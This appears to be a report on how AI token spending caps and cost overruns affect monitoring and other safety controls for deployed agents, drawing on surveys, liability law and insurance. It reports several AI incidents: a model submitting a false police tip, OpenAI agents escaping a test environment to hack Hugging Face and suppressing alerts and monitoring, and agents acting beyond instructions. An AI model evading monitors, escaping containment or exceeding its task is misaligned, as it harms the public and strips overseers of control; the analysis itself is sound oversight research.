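Uber at first told employees to use AI as much as possible. Cox (2026) reports in *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* that Uber's chief technology officer then said the company had used its entire AI budget in four months. If that budget was meant to last the year, Uber was spending about three times the planned rate. It responded by capping the use of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. Landymore gives the cap as $1,500 a month per employee, but The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* gives it as $1,500 per tool. If the cap is per tool, an engineer who uses both tools can spend $3,000 a month.

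Apple and Walmart have introduced limits too, and similar controls are fairly common elsewhere. In KPMG's survey, 54 percent of organizations reviewed costs before approving AI projects, 53 percent had dashboards for monitoring costs, and 40 percent had usage or token budgets.

Companies introduce these controls to save money, but some can also stop a malfunctioning agent.

| Control | How it works | What it can stop | What it misses |
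|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cap | Refuses model calls once an employee or team has spent its allowance | Heavy use, late in the month | Almost any single harmful run |
| Cap per run | Ends a run at a set cost | An agent stuck in a loop or starting too many subagents | Harm done in the first few steps |
| Retry limit | Ends a run after a set number of failed attempts | Repeated payments or messages | The first wrong payment |
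| Cost alert | Notifies someone when spending jumps | Nothing, unless that person acts | Anything that costs little |
| Gateway | Passes every model call through one program that counts, records and can refuse it | Any agent that uses it, once someone blocks that agent | Agents that employees run through other accounts |

A monthly cap is a weak safety control because it is so large. At $1.80 for a 40-step run, a $1,500 cap allows more than 800 runs. At the token prices used earlier, a cap of $5 per run would stop an agent after about 90 steps, while the monthly cap would allow 300 runs of that length.

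Retry limits matter most when an action has worked but the agent registers a failure. If the retailer's payment system pays a $100 refund but the confirmation gets lost, an agent with no limit might pay the refund dozens of times, while a limit of two retries caps the total at $300. A better solution would be to give each refund a reference number and have the payment system ignore repeats, so that the customer receives $100 however often the agent tries.

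Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm. If the retailer's agent cancels an order and reaches its cap before paying the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. A well-designed cap lets the agent finish or reverse what it has started, or passes the case to a person.

The cap may also switch off a safety check. If the retailer's LLM judge and its agent share a token budget, both could stop when it runs out on the 25th of the month. The manager might then restore the agent, because customers are waiting, and leave the judge off until the 1st. An engineering team could have the same problem, since GitHub's automated code review already draws on the same credits as its coding agent. A separate budget for checks would prevent this, as would a rule that the agent can't run without them.

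Alerts work only if they reach someone who can stop the agent. If they go to engineers with no authority over the budget, an agent sending customers the wrong letters could keep doing so until the finance department sees the invoice, even though its unusual spending was visible on the first day.

### Harmful actions that cost almost nothing

In July 2026, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported the incident in October. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

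No spending limit would have stopped this. If the model read 20,000 tokens and wrote 500 to fill in the form, that step would cost 18 cents without caching, even at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, a far more powerful model. It would not reach a cap, trigger a cost alert or count as a retry. An access limit that kept the agent from submitting forms on outside websites would have prevented the tip, as would requiring a person to approve each submission. A daily search of the agent's records for such submissions could have found the tip within a day instead of two months.

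Spending caps also get looser when a company moves to cheaper models. If a new model costs a fifth as much per run, the same $1,500 pays for five times as many runs, which allows five times as much potential harm. To limit harm, a company has to cap the agent's actions rather than its spending. The retailer could, for example, limit its agent to 50 refunds an hour, or to opening one customer's address record per conversation. These limits would stay the same when token prices fell.

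### The case against rationing

Some critics think companies should not limit employees' use of AI at all. In an opinion piece, Cohen and Joe Mohen, the chairman of a robotics company, argue that managers should compare what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI, rather than manage the number of tokens each employee uses. One company they invest in was quoted $60,000 for a new website. Three employees who had never built a website made it with AI in three days, using a few hundred dollars of tokens. Cohen and Mohen estimate that an ordinary office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses only about $6 of tokens a month, so a cap on everyone would save very little.

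In July, the consulting firm Accenture advised other companies against blanket cuts and said that in nearly every deployment it had examined, fewer than 10 percent of users and workflows accounted for most of the bill. On October 1, it began paying centrally for only $29 of Claude use per employee per month and charging anything above that to projects. Accenture denies that this is a firm limit, but *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reports that some employees had been spending up to $1,000 a month and were looking for ways to keep their access.

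Some evidence supports the view that caps restrict valuable work. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the companies earning the most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that costs constrained their use of coding agents. But there were only 92 of these companies, and they may run into limits more often simply because they use coding agents more.

Rationing can also weaken safety if employees respond by using personal accounts. The company would then have no records of those runs and no way to stop them, while its exposure stayed the same or grew. Charging heavy use to a project is better in this respect, because the run stays on the company's systems and one manager is responsible for it. But that manager has a new reason to economize. More than 65 percent of Accenture's bookings are fixed-price contracts, and on those contracts the cost of extra tokens for an LLM judge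 would come out of the firm's margin.

Cohen and Mohen's examples leave out the cost of checking the work. When they asked an AI system only to reformat slides for a board presentation, it also checked the facts and recommended offering 40 percent less for a company they wanted to buy. They were pleased and lowered their bid. But a system that goes beyond its instructions is less welcome if it can send emails or make payments. And three people who have never built a website may not notice if theirs exposes customers' data.

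Their argument better supports paying for both the tokens and the checks. If a $60,000 website costs a few hundred dollars to build, the company could spend $5,000 on a security review and still save about 90 percent. They also warn that a company can't recover from being left behind. Leaking a customer's address can't be undone either, so the same reasoning supports caution about which jobs to give an agent.

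### From cost records to safety records

A cost review could improve safety if it led a company to keep better records of its agents or withdraw permissions the agents didn't need. Public accounts of this are hard to find, but Amazon offers a partial example. It scrapped an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by their AI use after people gamed it and drove up computing costs, according to The Next Web. This removed a reason for employees to start pointless runs, which cost money and could still go wrong, and the company didn't have to cut any checks.

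Surveys provide weaker evidence. KPMG reports that organizations with a clearer view of their AI costs were more likely to have formal reviews, usage monitoring and spending controls. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), 86 percent of organizations with an established return on AI had a formal system for managing AI across departments, compared with 31 percent of those still experimenting. Neither result shows that cost pressure led to better controls, since well-run companies may be better at all of these things. Rita Sallam of Gartner, quoted by CIO Dive, advises companies to invest in governance and security while they cut costs, but her advice doesn't show what companies actually do.

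Tracking each agent's costs should make safety incidents somewhat easier to investigate. To divide a bill among its agents, the retailer has to record which agent made each model call, when, and for which task. Someone investigating a leaked address needs the same information. In Mavvrik's survey, 15 percent of organizations running agents couldn't attribute the costs to particular agents, teams or anything else, and they would probably struggle to trace a harmful action too.

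However, a cost record usually contains only the number of tokens, not what the agent did with them. For the false police tip, it might show one very cheap call on a certain afternoon but not the form the model submitted. Once all the retailer's calls pass through a gateway, saving the full transcripts would add very little to the bill, although someone would still have to read them.

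## What surveys show about safety work and safety budgets

A firm can only cut safety checks that it already does. Surveys and interviews from 2025 suggest that most firms with agents kept records of what the agents did and had people review the results, but far fewer tested their agents systematically. Security budgets have grown since then, though much of the new money has little to do with agents.

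### Checks on agents in 2025

Pan and colleagues finished collecting their data in November 2025, before the price changes of 2026. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected answers, like the retailer's 500 complaints. These teams relied on user comments, watching the live system, and A/B testing, which gives some users a new version of the agent and others the old one. Four of the other five teams built benchmarks from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets, and the fifth had experts write the correct answers from scratch. In regulated fields with no public data, collecting and labelling test cases took months, so the main obstacle to testing was experts' time rather than the cost of tokens.

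Customers bear the mistakes made in an A/B test, which looks cheap to the firm because it would have handled those customers anyway. Suppose the retailer tries a cheaper model on half of its 10,000 monthly refunds, and the model gets 2 percent wrong instead of 1 percent. In a month, the trial causes 50 extra errors before the retailer decides whether to keep the model.

In Pan and colleagues' survey, 74 percent of deployed agents used human evaluation. They describe these agents in their abstract as depending "primarily" on it, but the question allowed several answers, so the figure counts any use of human review. With 31 responses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 86 percent.

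Many teams also limited how much an agent could do alone. In the survey, 68 percent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Some agents could only read data. One investigated faults in live systems and wrote bug reports for engineers, but couldn't change the systems.

Rising costs could lead teams to loosen these limits, because each interruption takes up staff time. In the earlier example, a 40-step run costs about $1.80 in tokens. If a person checks it every ten steps at $2 a check, the total is $9.80. A single check at the end reduces that to $3.80. A manager who is over budget on tokens could save far more by letting the agent run longer without supervision than by shortening its prompts.

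The interviewed teams considered running costs negligible beside experts' pay, while 92 percent of firms in DataRobot's July 2025 survey said agents had cost more than expected. Both can be true, since a bill can be twice the forecast and still be small compared with a doctor's salary. But firms were still facing unexpected costs in 2025, and one of the interviewed teams had already moved a high-volume agent to a model on the company's own chips because inference was too expensive.

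*State of Agent Engineering* is a broader survey by LangChain, which sells software for building and testing agents. It received 1,340 responses between November 18 and December 2, 2025. In the table, observability means any way of seeing what an agent did. Offline evaluation uses a test set, and online evaluation grades live runs.

| Practice | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
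|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Records of individual steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluation | 52.4% | Not given |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

Recording a run is much cheaper than checking it. At least 49 percent of respondents with agents in production had observability but no online evaluation. Their logs would help an engineer investigate a complaint, but a leaked address could go unnoticed for months if nobody complained.

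These firms do no online evaluation, so a cost surprise can't make them cut it, but it could make them put off starting. That delay would count as crowding out, because the firm would do less safety work than if the forecast had been right, even though the delay wouldn't appear as a cut in any budget.

LangChain found that respondents named cost as an obstacle less often than in previous years, which it attributes to falling model prices. About a third named quality as the main obstacle, and 20 percent named slow responses. The sample leans toward small technology companies. Almost half of respondents worked at organizations with fewer than 100 people, and 63 percent worked in technology. People who answer a survey from a company that sells testing tools are also probably more interested in testing than most, so testing may be less common across all firms than in this sample.

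Teams already wanted better checks before prices changed. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) surveyed 95 people whose agents were serving live users in August 2025. Fewer than a third were satisfied with their observability and guardrails, and 62 percent planned to improve observability within a year. Among regulated companies, 42 percent planned to add controls such as approvals and reviews, compared with 16 percent of unregulated ones. This fits the earlier model, because a regulated company probably pays for more of the harm its agents cause.

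Regulated companies also have to repeat their tests more often. Seventy percent rebuilt or updated the software around their agents at least every three months, compared with 41 percent of unregulated companies. Teams with small deployments worried most about cost, while teams with heavy traffic worried more about speed and reliability, so the firms most worried about cost may be the least exposed to it.

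### Oversight by developers with generous token limits

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most participants worked at well-resourced companies with generous token limits, and costs mattered little in their decisions about oversight.

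The developers supervised agents in four ways. They set limits before a task, for example by listing files the agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent, sometimes writing part of the code themselves to show what they wanted. They occasionally watched the agent as it worked, but this was rare. They also reviewed the finished code, which they talked about most in the interviews. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let agents work almost freely on demonstrations.

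The developers took shortcuts even when they had plenty of tokens. Several treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or accepted code because it passed its tests. Others skimmed the changes, or trusted the agent when it used a software library they didn't know. One released a feature in a programming language they had started using only a month earlier.

These developers lacked time and attention. Agents produced a lot of unfamiliar code, and developers had to review the code again after each fix in case the agent had changed something else. If a researcher finds careless reviewing at a firm after a cost overrun, they therefore can't assume that the overrun caused it.

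The study suggests that tight token limits would reduce the kinds of oversight that use tokens. Reading code uses none, but several other habits do. One developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed, which roughly doubles the bill. The same developer had an agent draw diagrams of how data moved through large changes. Another found that an agent that had gone wrong rarely recovered, so it was better to start again with a new prompt. A developer close to a monthly cap might stop using the second agent, or try to rescue a failing run instead of paying for a new one.

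But a token limit could also encourage the good habit of splitting large jobs into small ones. The developers did this partly because small changes are easier to review. At the prices used earlier, four separate ten-step tasks cost $5.28 without caching, compared with $14.88 for one 40-step run. With caching, the saving is only 16 cents. One developer noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents began doing things nobody had asked for, so shorter sessions might be safer as well as cheaper.

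Weaker tests and developers who trust them may be the most dangerous combination. If a firm saves money by writing fewer tests, a developer who treats a passed test as proof that the code works won't read more of the code to compensate. This is an inference from the interviews. Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't study firms with tight budgets, but they recommend that others do.

### Security budgets and agents

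Many companies report security budgets, but these are an imperfect substitute for data on agent safety. The consulting firm BCG distinguishes between "security for AI", which protects AI systems, and "AI for security", which uses AI tools to defend the company. Only the first resembles safety engineering for agents, and it is narrower. Security teams mainly look for attacks and leaks, so they may not notice an agent that refunds the wrong customer by mistake.

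BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) presents a March 2026 survey of 302 security leaders. Their spending grew 12 percent in 2025, and more than 80 percent expected to keep raising budgets into 2027. These budgets cover all of cybersecurity, including cloud systems and customer data. About half of the leaders expected AI to raise security spending for one or two years before growth returned to normal, while 18 percent expected it mostly to shift money between categories.

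BCG asked about controls for securing agents, but only 70 leaders answered that question. Of these, 23 percent were using agent monitoring and logging, and another 37 percent were piloting it. Seventeen percent were using guardrails on agents' actions, and 34 percent were piloting them. A BCG article about the survey repeats the 23 percent figure without mentioning how few leaders answered. That figure represents about 16 companies, and the true share could plausibly be between 15 and 34 percent.

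The survey also found that companies with more of these controls suffered less from threats such as data leaking into AI tools. This is weak evidence against cutting controls, because it compares only 18 companies with at least seven controls to 26 with three or fewer. The companies with more controls may also have had larger and more skilled security teams.

RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026) comes from a group through which retailers and hospitality companies share information about security threats. It surveyed 201 heads of security in December 2025, and nearly 90 percent expected to invest more in AI-related security over the next 12 to 18 months. They gave these answers about its effect on their overall security budgets:

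| Effect of AI-related security work | Share |
|---|---|
| No meaningful effect | 42% |
| Moves existing money without raising the total | 28% |
| Raises the budget moderately | 26% |
| Reduces other security investments | 3% |
| Raises the budget significantly | 1% |

The report's summary exaggerates when it says the extra investment will come "largely by reallocating existing budgets", since only 28 percent of respondents chose that answer. Still, giving AI work more of a fixed budget leaves less for something else. With the 3 percent who reported reductions included, nearly a third of respondents described AI work displacing other security spending. This is different from an agent's token bill displacing checks on the agent.

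RH-ISAC's question covered both securing AI and using AI for security, so a retailer that moved money from staff training to AI threat detection would count among the 28 percent even if it had no agents. When RH-ISAC asked how security teams used AI, 63 percent said for detecting threats, 53 percent for reports or analysis, and 44 percent for automating incident response.

RH-ISAC's question about why security budgets shrink is the closest its survey comes to addressing the crowding-out hypothesis. Thirteen percent of respondents, or about 26 companies, expected a smaller security budget in 2026. Of these, 77 percent blamed company-wide cost cutting, and 14 percent, about four companies, blamed a shift of money or resources. The published answers do not include agent bills as a cause.

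A smaller security budget doesn't always mean less work. One retail security chief told RH-ISAC about saving money by passing some tasks to other departments, which still did them. Conversely, if a security department takes over monitoring the retailer's agent from the engineering team, security spending rises even though the amount of monitoring stays the same.

Exabeam, a security-software company, commissioned a survey of 750 people responsible for IT security, also in December 2025. *From Adoption to Accountability* reports that AI was both the main reason for budget increases and the first thing that companies would cut, each at 44 percent. Both figures are about AI for security, such as software that sorts through alarms, and not about checks on agents, so they support crowding out less directly than they seem to.

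The second figure is also weaker evidence than it appears. Exabeam asked respondents to choose up to three of seven areas that would be "first at risk" if the budget fell by 10 percent. On average, 35 percent chose each area, so AI's 44 percent is only modestly higher. The question was hypothetical for almost everyone, since 95 percent expected larger budgets and only 1 percent expected smaller ones.

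A stronger result came from a question that allowed only one answer: 32 percent said AI was the hardest security investment to justify, while 12 percent chose cloud security, the next most common answer. Checks on agents may also be hard to justify. Another 32 percent said the spread of AI across their business was driving up the security budget. The increase probably includes some spending on securing agents, but Exabeam didn't ask how much.

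### No survey links overruns to checks

No published survey appears to have measured whether a cost overrun changed what a firm spent on monitoring, evaluation or guardrails. The surveys of cost surprises described earlier covered other responses, such as changes to rollouts. Mavvrik's published results don't show whether any of the spending freezes it found stopped a company from buying a monitoring tool.

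The closest dataset is the one behind the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026). IBM surveyed 2,000 technology executives between January and April 2026, mostly at large organizations. Their cloud costs had exceeded the original projections by 48 percent on average. IBM also scored how well each organization governed its agents, based on seven features:

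- a clear owner for each agent
- limits on what it can access
- monitoring of its activity
- a way to override it
- a risk assessment before release
- a procedure for undoing its actions
- a formal governance framework

IBM therefore has measures of overspending and safety work for the same organizations, but doesn't compare the two in its report. It instead reports that organizations that built controls into their systems deployed 16 times as many agents as those that relied on manual governance, and had 18 percent higher operating margins. Organizations with strong financial management deployed 2.4 times as many agents as others without devoting more of their IT budgets to AI. IBM, which sells technology and consulting services to such companies, cautions that these associations don't prove causation.

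Comparing IBM's two measures would be interesting, but it would not settle whether overruns lead companies to cut monitoring. Cloud costs include much more than agents, and some of the projections may date from before a company had any agents. IBM also measured governance only once, so its data cannot show whether a company with a large overrun and weak monitoring cut its monitoring after the overrun or never had much.

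Counting incidents wouldn't solve this problem, because a company that monitors less detects fewer of them. The organizations in IBM's survey detected an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year, and about nine of these took more than four hours to resolve.

TrueFoundry (2026), a vendor of software for running AI models, also asked about both subjects. Its April survey of more than 200 deployments found that 41 percent saw their inference costs only after incurring them, and 76 percent lacked fully unified logs across their models and agents. The headline figures don't show how many had both problems. If the problems were unrelated, about 31 percent would have both, and a much larger share would suggest that firms with poor visibility into their costs often have poor visibility into their agents' actions too. Even that wouldn't show that high bills had led anyone to cut logging.

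### Why these surveys can't separate crowding out from growth

Suppose three retailers each double their agent runs from 100,000 to 200,000 a month and raise monthly safety spending from $20,000 to $30,000, but only one of them has crowded out safety work. In a survey, all three would report a 50 percent increase in safety spending. All three would also have cut spending per run from 20 cents to 15, so neither figure could be used to tell which retailer had crowded out safety work.

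| Retailer | Why spending per run fell | Checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| A | Half of the original $20,000 was a fixed cost, which didn't grow | Unchanged |
| B | Every check costs money per run, and the manager used the missing $10,000 to cover a token overrun | Down by a quarter |
| C | Every check costs money per run, and the retailer is still hiring the extra reviewers | Down by a quarter for now |

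To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how much of each firm's safety spending was fixed, what share of runs the firm checked before and after, and why that share changed. But the surveys described here mostly cover whether a firm has a control or whether its spending rose.

As more firms adopt agents, the share that check them can also fall, even if no firm cuts back. Suppose 60 of 100 firms with agents use online evaluation. A year later, all 60 still use it, but another 100 firms have adopted agents and only 20 of them use it. The overall share has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. Newcomers could have a large effect because so many companies have adopted agents. By July 2026, 95 percent of enterprises were running at least one company-funded agent workflow, according to IDC (2026).

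Comparing different surveys doesn't show change over time either, because they reach different people. In Cleanlab's survey, 95 of 1,837 respondents, or 5 percent, had agents in production. Three months later, LangChain reported 57 percent among its own respondents, and adoption can't have risen that quickly.

Figures on monitoring vary just as widely. Splunk, another software vendor, surveyed 650 heads of security for *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), which adds a third measure to those from LangChain and BCG.

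| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, late 2025 | People at organizations with agents in production | Any form of observability | 94% |
| BCG, March 2026 | 70 security leaders | Agent monitoring and logging in use | 23% |
| Splunk, 2026 | 650 heads of security | A dedicated security team for AI agents | 78% |

A likely reason for the gap between the first two rows is that engineers keep records to fix bugs, and security leaders don't count those records as monitoring or don't know about them. This is more likely than three quarters of firms' monitoring disappearing within four months, just as AI bills were attracting attention. BCG also counted pilots separately. Splunk's figure is about teams, and a company can have a dedicated team that examines very few runs.

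Several surveys published in 2026 describe a period before that year's largest price changes. RH-ISAC and Exabeam collected their answers in December 2025, BCG in March 2026 and IBM by April, so their results can't show how firms responded to GitHub's move to usage-based pricing in June.

Plans and expectations are a poor substitute for data on what companies later did. According to BCG, security leaders expected spending to grow by 7 percent in 2025, but it grew by 12 percent. In RH-ISAC's survey, companies' average security maturity scores didn't change between 2024 and 2025, yet their security chiefs projected an 11 percent rise for 2026. Similarly, the 62 percent of teams in Cleanlab's survey that planned to improve observability could have spent more than they intended or done nothing.

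Survey answers about "governance" can be ambiguous even when they are accurate. Microsoft's *The economics of agent optimization* recommends governing agents both to keep them secure and to control their costs. A firm that bought a spending dashboard after an overrun could truthfully say that it had invested in agent governance, without checking any more of its agents' actions. Smith reports that more than half of the firms in Mavvrik's survey called themselves advanced in AI governance, but only 3 percent had forecast their AI costs to within 10 percent. Questions worded this way will tend to make careful deployment look more common than it is.

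A link between overruns and weak controls could also run in either direction. IDC (2026) believes that early governance keeps overruns small, whereas the crowding-out hypothesis is that large overruns weaken controls. In either case, a single survey would find large overruns at firms with weak controls.

Surveys may also include too few firms without overruns to allow a useful comparison. If 93 percent of companies exceed their AI budgets, as McKinsey reports, a survey of 300 would include only about 21 that stayed within budget. The share of firms using monitoring would have to differ between the two groups by roughly 22 percentage points before a researcher could rule out chance. Comparing firms with small and large overruns would work better, if surveys recorded the size of overruns.

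Researchers could learn more from the systems' own records than from another survey. A company that sells tracing software may be able to see how many runs each customer makes, what share of those runs the customer grades, and how many tokens the runs use. It could compare customers whose bills jumped in June 2026 with similar customers whose bills didn't, and see whether the first group began grading fewer runs. Customers that cancelled the software to save money would drop out of the data, so researchers would have to count them separately or miss the largest cuts. Pan and colleagues say they are following up their study with direct audits of deployed systems. Repeated audits of the same firms could show which checks they drop after a large bill.

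## Liability, legal duties, insurance and budget rules

A manager who needs to cover a cost overrun can usually dismiss reviewers or switch off a monitor without asking anyone outside the company. She has less reason to do so if a court could make the company pay for harm its agents cause, a law requires the checks, or an insurer charges more without them. The company's own budget rules could also prevent her from moving money out of the safety budget. But at the end of 2026, the law requires monitoring for few agents, and few firms have insurance that offers better terms for monitoring.

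### Firms that can't pay

Liability gives a firm a reason to keep a monitor only if the firm has assets to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm as if it caused only $30,000. Such a firm is "judgment-proof" because it can't pay what a court orders. In the earlier model, its loss share would be at most 30 percent.

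Suppose a start-up with $30,000 runs an agent that has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $100,000 of harm. A monitor that costs $4,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $5,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying overall. But the start-up can lose no more than its $30,000. The monitor would therefore save it only 5 percent of that, or $1,500, so the start-up would not buy it. If the law makes firms pay for all the harm they cause (strict liability), the monitor pays for itself only at a start-up with more than $80,000.

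As in the earlier model, the start-up may also run an agent whose expected harm exceeds its earnings. If the agent earns $6,000 a year and its expected harm is $10,000, the start-up still comes out ahead because it expects to lose only $3,000 to accidents.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts regard the monitor as reasonable care, buying it frees the start-up from liability, so the start-up will buy it once it has more than $40,000. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that strict liability can lead to more care than a negligence rule when care costs money, as a monitor does, although that doesn't happen in this example.

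An unexpected cost can itself make a firm judgment-proof. A start-up with $50,000 would buy the monitor under the negligence rule. After a $20,000 overrun, it has $30,000 left, and dropping the monitor becomes cheaper.

The retailer could pay for almost any mistake its agent makes. Liability may still have little effect on the retailer, because customers may not notice a mistake or may not think it worth suing over. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. Either these companies' systems have done little harm so far, or few people have traced the harm to them.

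### Deployer or vendor

A customer harmed by an agent will usually claim against the company that deployed it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The deployer may then try to recover the money from its vendor, but business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost sales. Under such a cap, a start-up that pays its vendor $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, however much harm the agent did. Halving its bill by moving to a cheaper model would lower the cap to $12,000.

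*Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) explains that under the amended law, if an automated decision breaks Colorado's discrimination laws, the developer and the deployer are each liable for their own share of the fault. A company can't use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to someone else. The developer isn't liable if the deployer used the system for a purpose it wasn't sold for.

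Neither company has to cover the other's share, so victims are not fully compensated when one of them cannot pay. Suppose a lending start-up and its vendor cause $1 million of harm, and a court assigns 70 percent of the fault to the start-up, which has only $100,000. The vendor pays $300,000, the start-up pays $100,000, and the victims go without the other $600,000. If the vendor had to cover the whole amount, it would have a strong reason to make sure its customers kept monitoring. Shavell recommends extending liability this way where the other party has money and some control over the risk.

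### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safeguards. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

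California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the public at large. These claims let the state act without waiting for an injured customer to sue, which would be useful against a deployer whose agent did a little harm to many people. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

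He is also asking for $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 cases were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, not much more than the retailer pays one engineer in a year. If the court instead found that a million users were misled about safety and counted each as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

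OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. The court has not yet ruled on the claims.

The case could discourage companies from looking for problems. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that had never checked would have had nothing to disclose. But the suit also alleges that OpenAI missed obvious signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack and withheld information from investigators, so keeping records and acting on them may still be legally safer than keeping none.

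This is an imperfect test for a company like the retailer because OpenAI built the models itself, the attack happened during testing, and Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety rather than a budget overrun. But if California wins, a lawyer could make a similar argument against a deployer whose emails show that it dropped a monitor to save $10,000 a month.

### Monitoring duties in Europe and the United States

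The EU's AI Act requires some safety work directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, but the version in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, dated July 27, keeps the oversight duty.

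These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that most of the Act took effect on August 2, 2026, but that the amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards weren't ready. The high-risk rules will apply to the uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Until December 2027, a company that stops monitoring its hiring agent doesn't violate Article 26.

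Even once the duties apply, they will protect some checks better than others. Keeping six months of transcripts from 100,000 ten-step runs a month takes only about 60 gigabytes, so a company has little reason to delete them. The amount of monitoring required depends on the provider's instructions. If they require the deployer to check every decision, checking a 1 percent sample would break the rule. If they require only regular checks, the deployer might cut its coverage from 50 percent to 1 percent and still comply.

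Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. It replaced a 2024 law that would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management program and assess their systems every year. The new law drops all three requirements and instead requires deployers to tell people about the system, explain decisions that go against them and keep records for three years.

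People can also ask for a human to reconsider an adverse decision, and the reviewer has to look at the evidence instead of deferring to the system. But the company has to offer this review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable", so a company with a large cost overrun might argue that it can no longer afford the reviewers.

Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company has 60 days after a warning to fix the problem, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the state has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations".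 A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay the start date, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes.

California has similar rules that start on the same day and could make dismissing reviewers expensive. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only when a company makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the system's output, analyze it and have the authority to change the decision. A lender that dismissed its reviewers, or let them approve everything at a glance, could become subject to the rules. It would then generally have to let customers opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human.

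Most of the agents described so far fall outside both the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's law.

| What the agent does | EU high-risk duties | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|
| Pays refunds for a retailer | No | No |
| Changes travel bookings | No | No |
| Writes software | Usually not | Usually not |
| Looks for payment fraud | No | No, specifically exempt |
| Ranks job applicants | From December 2027 | From January 2027 |
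| Assesses loan applications from individuals | From December 2027 | From January 2027 |

Other laws still apply. If the retailer's agent leaks a customer's address, the retailer may have broken data-protection law, even though neither of the two laws above required it to monitor the agent.

### How insurance could reward monitoring

Insurance can give even a judgment-proof firm a reason to be careful, because the firm pays the premium whether or not an accident happens. For the start-up with the $4,000 monitor, a premium that just covers the expected harm would be $10,000 a year without the monitor and $5,000 with it. After paying for the monitor, the start-up would therefore save $1,000.

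As Shavell points out, this works only if the insurer can tell how careful the firm is. The table compares the expected yearly cost of buying the monitor with that of going without it, for start-ups with $30,000 and $90,000. Like Shavell's analysis, it leaves out the fact that paying for care leaves the firm with less money to lose.

| Arrangement | $30,000 start-up: without / with | $90,000 start-up: without / with |
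|---|---|---|
| No insurance, strict liability | $3,000 / $5,500 | $9,000 / $8,500 |
| No insurance, negligence rule | $3,000 / $4,000 | $9,000 / $4,000 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check | $10,000 / $9,000 | $10,000 / $9,000 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can't check | $10,000 / $14,000 | $10,000 / $14,000 |

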